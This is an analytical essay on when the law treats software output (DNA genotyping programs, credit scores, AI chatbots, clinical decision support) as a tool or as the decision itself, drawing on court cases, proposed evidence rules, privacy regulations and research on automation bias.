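In a New Jersey case, lawyers argued over whether the defence could see how TrueAllele worked before a judge decided whether to admit its results. Prosecutors charged Corey Pickett and an alleged accomplice with firing into a crowd, killing one person and injuring a ten-year-old girl. The Associated Press (2021) reported that DNA from two guns and a ski mask was unsuitable for traditional analysis. TrueAllele then linked Pickett to the mask and one of the guns. Mark Perlin, the program's inventor, said its source code was a trade secret.

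The trial judge refused to order the release of TrueAllele's code, but an appeals court ruled in February 2021 that an independent expert could examine it before the admissibility hearing. The Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) welcomed the decision, though the clinic was not neutral, since it had filed a brief supporting that outcome. The appeals court included protections for the company's secrets in its order and did not say that TrueAllele was unreliable.

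Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* quotes Judge Fasciale's reasoning that "software is not immune from error" and that fairness required access. His court distinguished a program's design from the code meant to carry it out. Scientists may accept every formula in the design, but they cannot tell from the formulas whether a programmer typed them in correctly. The calculator comparison leaves out this problem because people already have good reason to believe that a calculator's buttons do what their labels say.

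In a brief defending STRmix in another New Jersey case, the State complained that most of the defence's experts had never tried the program, and argued that the volume of testing on known samples was enough to show it was reliable. This is a reasonable reply, because an expert could read all of a program's code and still not know how often it gives misleading results for a faint mixture. Testing is a better way to find that out, though it had missed FST's undisclosed function.

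### Who is the accuser in Wakefield?

The Confrontation Clause of the US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront and cross-examine witnesses. Courts apply the clause to "testimonial" statements, roughly those made for use in a prosecution. The person who made such a statement, the declarant, normally has to testify. In *People v Wakefield*, the defence argued that the declarant was a computer program.

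In 2010 someone strangled a man in his flat with the cord of a guitar amplifier. The state laboratory found the DNA on the cord too complex to compare with John Wakefield's DNA. For the back of the victim's collar, it could use only 4 of 15 loci, and reported a statistic of 1 in 1,088. The laboratory sent its data to Perlin's company, whose TrueAllele software calculated likelihood ratios of 5.88 billion for the cord and 170 quintillion for the collar.

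Wakefield's lawyers said that TrueAllele had done the work of a laboratory analyst and that Perlin was only a "surrogate" who would repeat its results. They wanted the source code. The trial judge asked how anyone would cross-examine a computer program. The lawyers answered that they would question Perlin after their experts had read the code. The judge refused the request because they could already cross-examine Perlin, who had developed the program.

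The case reached the New York Court of Appeals in 2022. DiFiore wrote for a majority of four, with Judges Garcia, Singas and Cannataro. The majority agreed with Wakefield that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, because the company had made it at the prosecution's request for use against him. But it rejected the idea that the source code was the declarant, because programmers had written the code long before the trial, it contained no accusation of a crime, and nobody could cross-examine it. The majority also emphasised that the program runs only after an analyst has reviewed the data and set the parameters.

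It cited *Bullcoming v. New Mexico*, a US Supreme Court case about a blood-alcohol test, in support. Another analyst had testified in place of the one who ran the test. Defenders of that arrangement argued that the machine was the "true accuser" and the absent analyst a "mere scrivener". The Supreme Court disagreed because, besides reporting the machine's number, the absent analyst had certified that the sample arrived intact and that he had tested it properly.

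In *Bullcoming*, treating the machine as the accuser would have deprived the defendant of a witness. Wakefield, the defendant in the later New York case, called the DNA program his accuser to get more information about it. Both courts rejected the idea, which protected Bullcoming but left Wakefield without the program's code. This doesn't mean the New York majority misread *Bullcoming*, but the Supreme Court had not had to consider software that generated conclusions about whose DNA was present.

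One of the majority's reasons, that nobody can cross-examine code, is hard to accept. It shows that cross-examination doesn't suit a program, but it doesn't show who produced the accusation. Before TrueAllele ran, nobody had worked out that the evidence on the cord was 5.88 billion times more probable if Wakefield had contributed DNA.

Perlin's presence is a better reason. The trial judge had described him as both the analyst and the developer, and the majority said he fully understood the program's methods. Few defendants get to question such a witness, and in most STRmix cases the witness is a laboratory analyst who did not write the program. Perlin had testified that the main barrier to adopting software like his was training analysts well enough to explain it in court.

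Judge Rivera, joined by Judges Wilson and Troutman, concurred in the result but disagreed with most of the majority's reasoning, including its view of the division of labour between analyst and software. She said that someone using TrueAllele was an analyst "in name only". Perlin had testified that "the computer does the work, we don't", and had called TrueAllele an expert system that makes its own inferences.

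Rivera thought the trial judge should have excluded TrueAllele's results because no independent scientist had reviewed the code. Perlin had published the general mathematics, but she compared this to a student writing down the right equation and an answer without showing the working. A teacher would at least know the correct answer, whereas nobody knows the correct ratio for a crime-scene sample. The majority replied that TrueAllele had been through about 25 validation studies and had given accurate results on known samples.

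On confrontation, Rivera named Perlin as a declarant but thought that nobody could question him effectively without the code. She called Wakefield's claim to the code "compelling" and wrote that TrueAllele's artificial intelligence had made testimonial statements as surely as a human witness. But she did not decide whether the Constitution entitled him to it. Three witnesses had testified that he confessed, and she concluded that any error was harmless. His own DNA expert had also agreed that his DNA was on the cord and the collar, and argued only that it might have got there indirectly.

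The majority and Rivera relied on the same testimony about what analysts do. An analyst tells TrueAllele how many contributors to assume, checks whether repeated runs agree, and can ask for a longer run or tell the program to allow for decayed DNA. According to Perlin, most of the questions are preset, though trained analysts can ask more complicated ones. The phrase "in name only" seems too strong, since the number of contributors can greatly change a ratio. An analyst can testify well about the settings she chose, but choosing them would not let her tell a jury whether 5.88 billion was the right size for the ratio.

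Later defendants may still be able to obtain the code. The majority noted that Wakefield's lawyers had never made a proper motion showing a particular need for it, and Rivera observed that the court had not decided whether a defendant could have it under a protective order.

New York's judges have been stricter about which person testifies. Accurso's *New York Court of Appeals Reverses Conviction* describes a robbery case in which a laboratory scientist testified about DNA from a phone. The Court of Appeals overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not shown that she was sufficiently involved in the final step, when the DNA profile is generated.

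### Could a program be a witness?

Rivera cited the law professor Andrea Roth, who had argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that a machine can be a witness under the Constitution. Roth starts from the idea that some machine output, like a person's testimony, is only as reliable as its source. A jury that hears a program's conclusion has to trust the program, even if a human reads the conclusion aloud.

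Roth identifies several ways in which that trust might be misplaced. A designer could build a program to give false results, its output could be unclear or incomplete, or its analysis could be unsound. For DNA software, the output might be incomplete if it gives a likelihood ratio without disclosing that a locus was deleted, and the analysis would be unsound if it used drop-out rates that don't fit decayed samples. Someone who only operated the program might not know about either problem.

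In her account, the right to confront a machine means a meaningful chance to challenge its credibility, not to put a computer on the witness stand. That could include access before trial, tests with different inputs, and rules for designing and operating the program. Collins's lawyers would have benefited more from this than from more time questioning the analyst, because they wanted to know what result FST would give with a different number of contributors.

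One reply is that only people can be witnesses. A program cannot swear an oath or commit perjury, and jurors cannot learn anything from its demeanour. If TrueAllele is a witness, it is hard to explain why the instrument that measured the peaks is not one. Judges already have ways to deal with unreliable instruments, including admissibility hearings and orders to disclose evidence. A proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence, Rule 707, also focuses on reliability.

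The Pickett ruling supports part of this reply, since it gave the defence access to code without calling the program a witness. But an admissibility hearing and the right to confrontation serve different purposes. As Rivera noted, the Supreme Court has held that the Confrontation Clause requires testing evidence in a particular way, by cross-examination. Good validation results may persuade a judge to admit a ratio, but they do not remove a defendant's right to question whoever made the accusation. If the accusation comes partly from a program that the witness cannot explain, that right loses much of its value.

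In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the US Supreme Court made it harder to replace one human witness with another. An analyst had tested suspected drugs and later left the state laboratory. A colleague who had taken no part in the testing read her notes and report, then testified to his own opinion about what the substances were. The Arizona courts had allowed this, reasoning that her records only explained the basis for his opinion.

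The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. If an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and the statements support it only if they are true, the prosecution is offering them as true. The defendant has a right to confront the analyst if the statements were also testimonial. The Court left it to the Arizona courts to decide whether they were.

This could affect laboratories like the one Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues studied, where one analyst testifies for everyone who worked on the sample. If the witness's ratio depends on a colleague's decision that a mixture came from three people, repeating that decision in court looks much like *Smith*. The defence would have a good argument that the colleague should testify, provided her record of the decision was testimonial.

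*Smith* is harder to apply to the program's own output. The witness's opinion depends on the ratio being right, but the case was about statements by an absent person. A defendant could argue that the absent person is the developer, whose assumptions are in the code. The majority in *Wakefield* would answer that the developer wrote the code long before the crime, for general use, and accused nobody. On that reasoning, *Smith* would help a defendant question the people who chose the inputs but would not give him access to the program.

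### Control in one argument, objectivity in another

A prosecutor who wants a likelihood ratio admitted has reason to stress how little it depends on the analyst. If the defence then argues that the program is the real accuser, the prosecutor has reason to emphasise the analyst's control over the process instead.

In *Wakefield*, TrueAllele was described both as removing human judgement and as relying on it. At the admissibility stage, the defence complained that the program "abandons the human element". The New York trial court saw this as an advantage, because the program eliminated examiner bias and could infer genotypes without using the suspect's profile. In 2022 the appeal majority also described the program as assessing genotypes objectively. But when the majority explained why the code was not the declarant, it emphasised the analyst's review of the data and choice of parameters.

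Both descriptions can be true. An analyst might choose the number of contributors before seeing the suspect's profile, and the program might then weigh the genotypes the same way for everyone. But each description weakens the argument that the other supports. If the analyst's choices strongly affect the ratio, a judge needs evidence that this analyst chose well, which studies of the program alone cannot provide. But if her choices make little difference, cross-examining her does little to test the ratio.

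A judge could deal with this by asking who can answer questions about each step. An analyst can explain why she counted three contributors. To question the genotype weights, the defence needs a witness who understands the program, or enough access to test it. Gissantaner's lawyers had that access. They did not object on appeal to how much source code they could see or how freely they could run STRmix with different settings. Sutton could therefore leave their remaining doubts to cross-examination with more confidence than Schwartz could in *Carter*.

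## Where the law separates a tool from a decision

Judges in the DNA cases could deal with one program at a time, but people who write general rules need a line between a tool and a decision that will also work for programs nobody has built yet. They have tried three tests. A software test depends on the kind of program that produced the output. An understanding test depends on whether the expert can explain or check that output. A conduct test depends on what the person actually did before acting on it. The tests correspond, in order, to three claims in the "just a tool" argument: that the calculations are simple, that the expert can judge the result, and that she controls it. Most real rules combine these tests, and a few appear to use one test but apply another in practice.

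### Thermometers, scales and Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 governs expert witnesses. The side that calls an expert has to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. If the expert used a program, the judge can examine the program's reliability too. But a lawyer can avoid all this by leaving the expert out. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. (Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee.)

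Something similar has already happened with a simpler device. The papers the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) compiled for its May meeting describe *United States v. Gafford*, a 2025 case about stolen mail. A woman whose mail had not reached her mailed an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her own address and tracked it to Gafford's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had first tested one by mailing it to her brother, and it had arrived. An appeals court accepted her evidence under a lenient rule about whether a process gives accurate results.

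The committee proposed Rule 707 as a remedy and released it for public comment in August 2025. Machine output offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same statement from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The rule would not have affected most of the DNA evidence described earlier, because analysts testify as experts.

The rule needed an exception for everyday devices. No witness can tell that a bag weighs 28.4 grams by lifting it, so a judge applying the rule literally might have required proof of reliability for every kitchen scale. An early draft quoted by Law360 exempted "the output of basic scientific instruments", and the published version changed "basic" to "simple". The committee's explanatory note listed a mercury thermometer, an electronic scale and a battery-operated digital thermometer as examples.

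Those examples show why the line is hard to draw. A mercury thermometer is simple to use and simple inside. Some digital thermometers predict the final temperature from how fast the reading rises in the first few seconds. The AirTag is simple to use but not inside, since it relies on strangers' phones to find its position. "Simple" might mean that anyone can operate the device, that anyone can understand it, or that everyone already trusts it, and a judge would get different answers from each meaning.

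According to Furman, most commenters also thought the word "machine" was too broad. WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. Three of the written comments supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

One product can also fall on both sides of the line. Cellebrite makes software that police use to copy the contents of phones. At the May meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that a straight copy might not need an expert, but that this changes if someone feeds the copied data into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships. The law professor Andrea Roth drew the same distinction between extracting data and analysing it, for instance to work out who a suspect's key contacts are.

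This line is better than the one between simple and complicated instruments, though it can also be blurry. Suppose a program copies 4,000 messages from a suspect's phone, ranks the recipients by how many messages each received and labels the top one "key contact". A clerk could do the counting and sorting by hand, but the label is a claim about a relationship, which an expert would have to defend. It could be badly wrong if the suspect sends most of his messages to his mother. Roth has suggested that the rule should cover "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Under that wording, a judge would examine the conclusion in the output instead of the machine that produced it.

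The committee's redraft dropped the exemption for instruments and replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Courts would still not need proof for facts beyond reasonable dispute, such as distances from Google Maps. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The Justice Department objected that judges would disagree about which technologies were beyond dispute, and noted that it defined artificial intelligence differently.

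On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to release the redraft for another round of comment. Its members wanted technologists and practising lawyers to examine it first. They also disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. The Justice Department called it anticipatory and would have preferred no rule, while Owens replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes the next step, an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, partly because AI is hard to define. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule more than three years from taking effect. Rule 707 is therefore not law, and a party can still try to offer a program's conclusions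 through a witness who does not understand them.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed a different solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He observes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally exclude it, and Bellin would extend that rule to statements by AI. The committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because its usual remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with a program. Bellin replies that hearsay law also has well-developed exceptions, which judges could use to sort good AI evidence from bad. His proposal would spare judges from treating every such program as an expert, but they would still have to decide whether outputs such as a thermometer reading count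 as statements by AI.

### California's exemption for calculators

California's privacy regulations mention calculators by name. The regulations give people certain rights when a business uses "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions about them, for example in lending or employment. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) approved the final version in July 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions.

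The regulations exclude calculators, spreadsheets, spellcheckers and web hosting, but Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision Making Technology Regulations* points out that the exclusion applies only if they "do not replace human decisionmaking". The regulations cover a technology only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A calculator that does neither would not be covered anyway, so the exclusion seems to remove almost nothing. It could still have some effect if "replace" meant something different from "substantially replace", but the law firm lists that distinction among the puzzles in the text.

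The exemption may reassure a business that is worried about its payroll spreadsheet, but it does not protect one that uses the spreadsheet to make decisions. A CPPA draft of the regulations made this explicit with the example of a business that relies on spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to dismiss. National Law Review mentions another draft example, about using a spreadsheet to decide on promotions, which the agency left out of the final text. A spreadsheet can still count as automated decision-making technology.

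It also does not matter whether the program uses AI. When a commenter asked the agency to put AI back into the definition, it declined, replying in CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* that the regulations already cover any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making. This avoids the problem that has stalled Rule 707, since nobody has to decide whether a formula is intelligent before deciding whether a person lost her job because of it.

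A business therefore stays outside California's regulations only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. National Law Review calls this the "human involvement" exception. The reviewer has to pass both an understanding test (knowing how to interpret the output) and a conduct test (analysing it).

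An earlier draft, from March 2024, was stricter (CPPA, 2024). It would also have covered a score that a human reviewer uses as a "primary factor" in a significant decision. Suppose a bank employee reads a whole loan application but gives the credit score more weight than anything else. The bank would have been using automated decision-making technology under that draft, but it probably isn't under the final text, provided she understood the score and really analysed the rest. The change gives businesses a strong reason to appoint reviewers, and how much protection the public gets then depends on whether those reviewers catch errors.

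### Experts who asked a program

American judges have begun to apply something like an understanding test to expert witnesses who use AI. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 case in Saratoga County, New York, a beneficiary of a family trust complained that the trustee should have sold the trust's property in the Bahamas years earlier. The beneficiary's damages expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the proceeds would have earned in an index fund and cross-checked his calculations with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot.

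According to the New York court's opinion, Ranson could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, which sources it had relied on or how it reached its answer. Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot for the value of $250,000 invested in the fund from the end of 2004 to January 2021, and got $949,070.97. On two other court computers, Copilot gave $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf wrote that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

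The variation was tiny, equivalent to about 0.02 percentage points in the annual return (8.64% against 8.66%). STRmix also gives slightly different answers each time, so variation alone is not a good reason to reject a program. But STRmix's users know where its variation comes from and can measure it. Nobody in Schopf's court could explain why Copilot's answers varied, and a compound growth calculation should have only one answer.

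Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. It produced a paragraph recommending that experts verify them, which he took as a sign that its developers recognised the need for supervision. They may well have done, but he had just decided not to trust Copilot's output, and a chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence of what its developers think.

Ranson's real mistakes were in his inputs and method. He started counting at the end of 2004, although the trust did not own the property until 2008. His first report left out property taxes for many of the years, and his second ignored the fact that the trustee had sold the property for $485,000. He used the index fund as a substitute for a fuller analysis that he described as the industry standard but too costly. A cross-check with Copilot could test only his arithmetic, which was almost entirely correct,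 so it would not have exposed these mistakes even if Copilot had done every multiplication perfectly.

Schopf had already found that the trustee did nothing wrong and that Ranson's figures were unreliable, so the AI made no difference to the outcome. He still held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that it should go through a Frye hearing before being admitted. He had criticised Ranson for not understanding Copilot, but the duty to disclose depends on the kind of software and would apply even if the expert understood it completely. His definition of AI includes any "computational mechanism" that simulates human intelligence, so judges who follow him will have to distinguish AI from ordinary software.

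In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, decided in Delaware in 2025, a damages expert used two commercial tools to value eight patents. According to an article in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the first tool, Derwent, gave each patent a "Combined Patent Impact" score for its importance relative to others, but the expert could not explain how it calculated the score. The court found his use of Derwent unreliable, as a test requiring experts to understand their tools would suggest.

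The expert did understand how the second tool, IPLytics, calculated a patent's competitive impact, but the court rejected that analysis too, because he had given the tool's input factors equal weight without any reason to think they contributed equally to a patent's value. One factor was the number of inventors named on the patent, which the court called a "dubious" sign of its value. Suppose one patent scores 8 for technical importance and 2 for its number of inventors, and another scores 4 and 6. With equal weights, both average 5. If the number of inventors has no bearing on value, the first patent scores twice as high as the second. An expert can choose the weights and understand the whole calculation, yet still have no good grounds for the result.

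In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight*, a 2025 case in a New York federal court, the defendant asked the judge to exclude a third expert's opinion because he had used ChatGPT. The plaintiff blamed his injury on a splitting maul, a heavy tool for splitting logs, whose head had come away from the handle. His expert had asked ChatGPT about the best way to attach such a head. The judge refused to exclude the opinion because the expert had consulted ChatGPT only after writing his report, to confirm conclusions based on decades of experience, so there was little risk that it had affected his judgement.

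In *Ferlito*, the order of events was at least as important as the expert's understanding of his subject. He had committed himself to an opinion before ChatGPT gave its answer, so anyone could see what he thought without it. That is closer to a test of conduct than of understanding. But if he would have kept his opinion whatever ChatGPT produced, a matching answer added little to his evidence, for much the same reason that re-running STRmix until its result matches an analyst's opinion adds little to the analyst's evidence.

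Requiring an explanation may exclude programs that work well for reasons nobody can fully describe. The committee's papers quote the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask which aircraft you would trust: one that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 flights but has no guaranteed explanation. Most people would presumably choose the second. The redraft of Rule 707 allowed for this view, since an expert could make up for a missing explanation by describing how the system was trained and presenting studies that showed a low error rate. The woman with the AirTag had evidence of this kind, but only from a single test.

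### Software that a doctor can check

US medical device law contains a more formal version of the understanding test. In 2016 Congress removed some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, which means that its makers do not need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from instruments.
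- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The guidance recommends that makers meet the last condition by describing in plain language how the program reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation. The doctor should also be able to see which facts about her patient the program used and which were missing.

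For example, a program might recommend half the usual dose of a drug because the patient's kidneys are working poorly, and show the blood test and the guideline it applied. A doctor can review that basis in a minute. Another program might combine 200 measurements into a 23% risk that the patient will develop a dangerous infection. It could list all 200, but the doctor would have no practical way to judge whether they indicate a risk of 23% or 3%, so she could not review the basis for the estimate.

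Time also matters because, as the FDA notes in its guidance, people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions and may not have time to review anything when a decision is urgent. The agency has relaxed its position on the form of the advice. In 2022 it treated a program that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under the 2026 revision, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

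Under the law, whether a program counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends and makes possible. A program does not become a medical device because a doctor accepts every recommendation without opening the explanation, and nobody checks whether she understands the explanation. This is reasonable for a rule about selling software, because a maker cannot supervise every doctor who buys it. But the exemption therefore shows only that the doctor had an opportunity to use her own judgement.

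### When a score is already the decision

European law puts more weight on conduct. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. A company might therefore hope to escape Article 22 altogether by putting a person at the end of the process.

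The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the distinction between a tool and a decision in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

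This is the "just a tool" argument from the toolmaker's side, and the Court rejected it. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender made a decision. The applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but it would not have to explain a decision it had not made.

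The argument about the gap is strong because it places the duty to explain on whoever can explain. The phrase "draws strongly" is harder to apply. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may have copied the score 97 times, or they may have studied each application and agreed with a score that was usually right. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so someone would have to find out what the staff read and what they did when the score conflicted with the rest of the file.

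European regulators' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions are more specific. A company cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The review has to be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The test in the *SCHUFA* ruling is slightly different. A lender's employee might consider all the data, have full authority to depart from the score, and still draw strongly on it because it is the best evidence she has. The guidelines suggest that she made the decision, while the ruling suggests that SCHUFA had already made one.

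In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act also permits more automated decisions than the GDPR does, provided that people can learn about them, contest them and get a human to intervene. In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, describes a meaningful reviewer as someone who considers other factors besides the recommendation, weighs up and interprets the recommendation, and does not apply it routinely.

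### Thirty seconds in a benefits office

The three tests can give opposite results for the same piece of work. For example, an officer who handles claims for emergency help with rent might use a program that awards points for low income, small savings, children and rent arrears, and recommends payment at 50 points or more. One claimant scores 47. The officer looks at the score and approves the refusal after thirty seconds. At that pace she could get through 900 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day.

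The claimant has £900 in savings, but someone typed £9,000, which lowered her score by ten points. With the right figure she would have scored 57 and received the money. Her bank statement is in the file, but the officer did not open it.

(Rule 707 would not govern this office, and neither would California's regulations, which apply to businesses, or the law on medical software. The example only borrows their ways of drawing the line.)

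Under a software test, whether the program counts as a tool depends on how it adds up the points. A spreadsheet with four weights looks like a calculator, and therefore a tool, while a model trained on thousands of past claims looks like something more. The claimant has lost her rent money either way. Even the spreadsheet's status is uncertain, because a spreadsheet that recommends refusal would seem to fit the definition of artificial intelligence in the redraft of Rule 707.

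An officer who designed the spreadsheet would easily pass a test of understanding. She could explain every weight to a judge, and a screen showing how each answer had affected the total would give her a basis for review, much as the FDA recommends for doctors. None of that would have helped the claimant, because the mistake was in the data, not the formula. A colleague who did not know how the program worked could have found it by comparing the savings figure with the bank statement.

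Understanding how the program works would be more useful if the error were in the program. Suppose the spreadsheet subtracted points for children when it should have added them. An officer who knew the intended weights might notice that a parent of four had scored strangely low. An officer who read the file carefully but did not know how the program worked would have no reason to suspect the score until she had formed her own view of the claim.

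Under a conduct test, the refusal looks like the program's decision because the officer considered only the score. Under *SCHUFA*, the score itself would probably be an automated decision because she drew so strongly on it. If an outside contractor had calculated it, the claimant could ask the contractor for an explanation. California requires the reviewer to analyse other relevant information, so the officer would not meet its standard even if she knew the formula.

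The table sets out how the tests would treat three versions of the officer.

| What the officer does | Software test | Understanding test | Conduct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the score from a spreadsheet she designed, without opening the file | Tool | Tool | Decision |
| Approves the score from a model she cannot explain, without opening the file | Decision | Decision | Decision |
| Reads the file, reaches her own view, then looks at a score she cannot explain | Decision | Decision | Tool |

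The officer in the last row resembles the expert in *Ferlito*. She is the most likely of the three to notice the bank statement, but two of the tests count against her because of a program that hardly affected her.

That makes the conduct test the best of the three for this purpose, but it should depend on whether the officer looked at the information that could have changed the result, not on how long she spent on the file. An officer could leave a file open for twenty minutes while she had lunch. If a claimant had declared savings of £200,000 and the limit was £16,000, thirty seconds would be enough to read one line of the bank statement and refuse.

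This test is also the hardest for the claimant to use. Her lawyer could learn what kind of program it was from its manual, and could question the officer to find out whether she understood it. But the record of the claim may show only that a named official approved the refusal at 10:42, whether or not she read every page. Unless the office keeps a log of which documents the officer opened, the claimant would have to rely on the officer's memory of one claim out of 900.

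## Complacency and automation bias: definitions and experiments with experts

Psychologists call following a tool's wrong advice a commission error. The benefits officer made one when she refused a claim after looking only at the score of 47. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. She would have made one if the program had been designed to flag doubtful savings figures and she had assumed the £9,000 figure was correct because no warning appeared.

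These terms describe what went wrong with a case, while automation complacency and automation bias describe what may be wrong with how the person works. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Bias means giving a tool's output more weight than it deserves relative to other available information. The officer may be complacent if she never opens bank statements, and she is biased if she opens this one, sees £900 and still trusts the score.

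One bad outcome doesn't prove complacency or automation bias. Reliance means acting on a tool's output, and it is appropriate when it matches how often the tool is right in similar cases. If the scores were wrong once in 10,000 claims, an officer who trusted them would occasionally refuse someone wrongly, but she might still be using her time well. An officer who never checked scores that were wrong once in ten claims would be complacent, even in a week when she made no mistakes.

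### When is low checking complacent?

Much of the early research took place in flight simulators. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. The volunteers noticed about a third of the engine faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing.

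In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students an aid that prompted them to respond to events on a simulated flight. These students responded to 59% of the events the aid missed, while students without it responded to 97%. Many also followed wrong prompts from the aid, even though the gauges showed the prompts were wrong and the researchers had told them the gauges were always right.

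Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this kind of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey argue that they overlap and that attention is central to both. A person with several things to do can't watch all of them closely. If an automatic system is nearly always right, it makes sense to watch something else, and because nothing bad usually happens, the habit grows, so nobody is watching when the system does make a mistake. Similarly, a person given a recommendation may consult less of the other evidence, or look at it without taking it in.

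This explanation is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to be lazy or to think that computers are infallible. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it. They also thought that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that researchers often inferred complacency from the errors people missed. Someone who checks a system as often as she should will still miss some errors, so researchers have to work out how often the system needed checking before they can call anyone complacent.

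A simple version of that calculation has four quantities. Let p be the chance that the tool is wrong, q the chance that a check catches the error, L the harm the error would do, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c

Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a check catches 80% of its errors, and each check takes ten minutes. On average, one check in 25 will prevent an error, so preventing one takes a little over four hours of checking. That is obviously worth it if the error could send someone to prison, but probably not if it would misfile an expense claim for £8. If the tool were wrong only once in a thousand cases, preventing one error would take about 208 hours. So someone who rarely checks might be complacent with one tool and sensible with another.

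Real monitoring is harder to model because each glance at one task takes time from the others. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best pattern of glances for a flight simulation with one automated task. That pattern was the same however reliable the automation was, which the formula above would not predict. When the researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others, but their efficiency improved over time. It should have got worse if they were growing complacent, so even the flight simulator results are open to dispute.

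### One result, two conclusions

Suppose an expert works through 1,000 cases with a tool that is wrong in 50 of them. Alone, she would be right in 800 cases, including 40 of those 50. With the tool, she is right in 951 cases, but only 20 of those 50.

| Correct answers | Tool right (950 cases) | Tool wrong (50 cases) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Tool alone | 950 | 0 | 950 |
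| Expert with tool | 931 | 20 | 951 |

Her accuracy rises from 80% to 95.1%, a gain of 151 correct answers, but the share of the tool's errors that she catches falls from 80% to 40%, so she misses 30 of them instead of 10. Supporters and opponents of buying the tool can therefore both cite this result accurately, since opponents can say that she was supposed to be the safeguard against the tool's errors.

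Neither of them is likely to mention that the tool alone would get 950 right. She improves on it by one case, because she rightly overrules it 20 times and wrongly overrules it 19 times. If she is there to correct the tool, so small an improvement hardly justifies her role.

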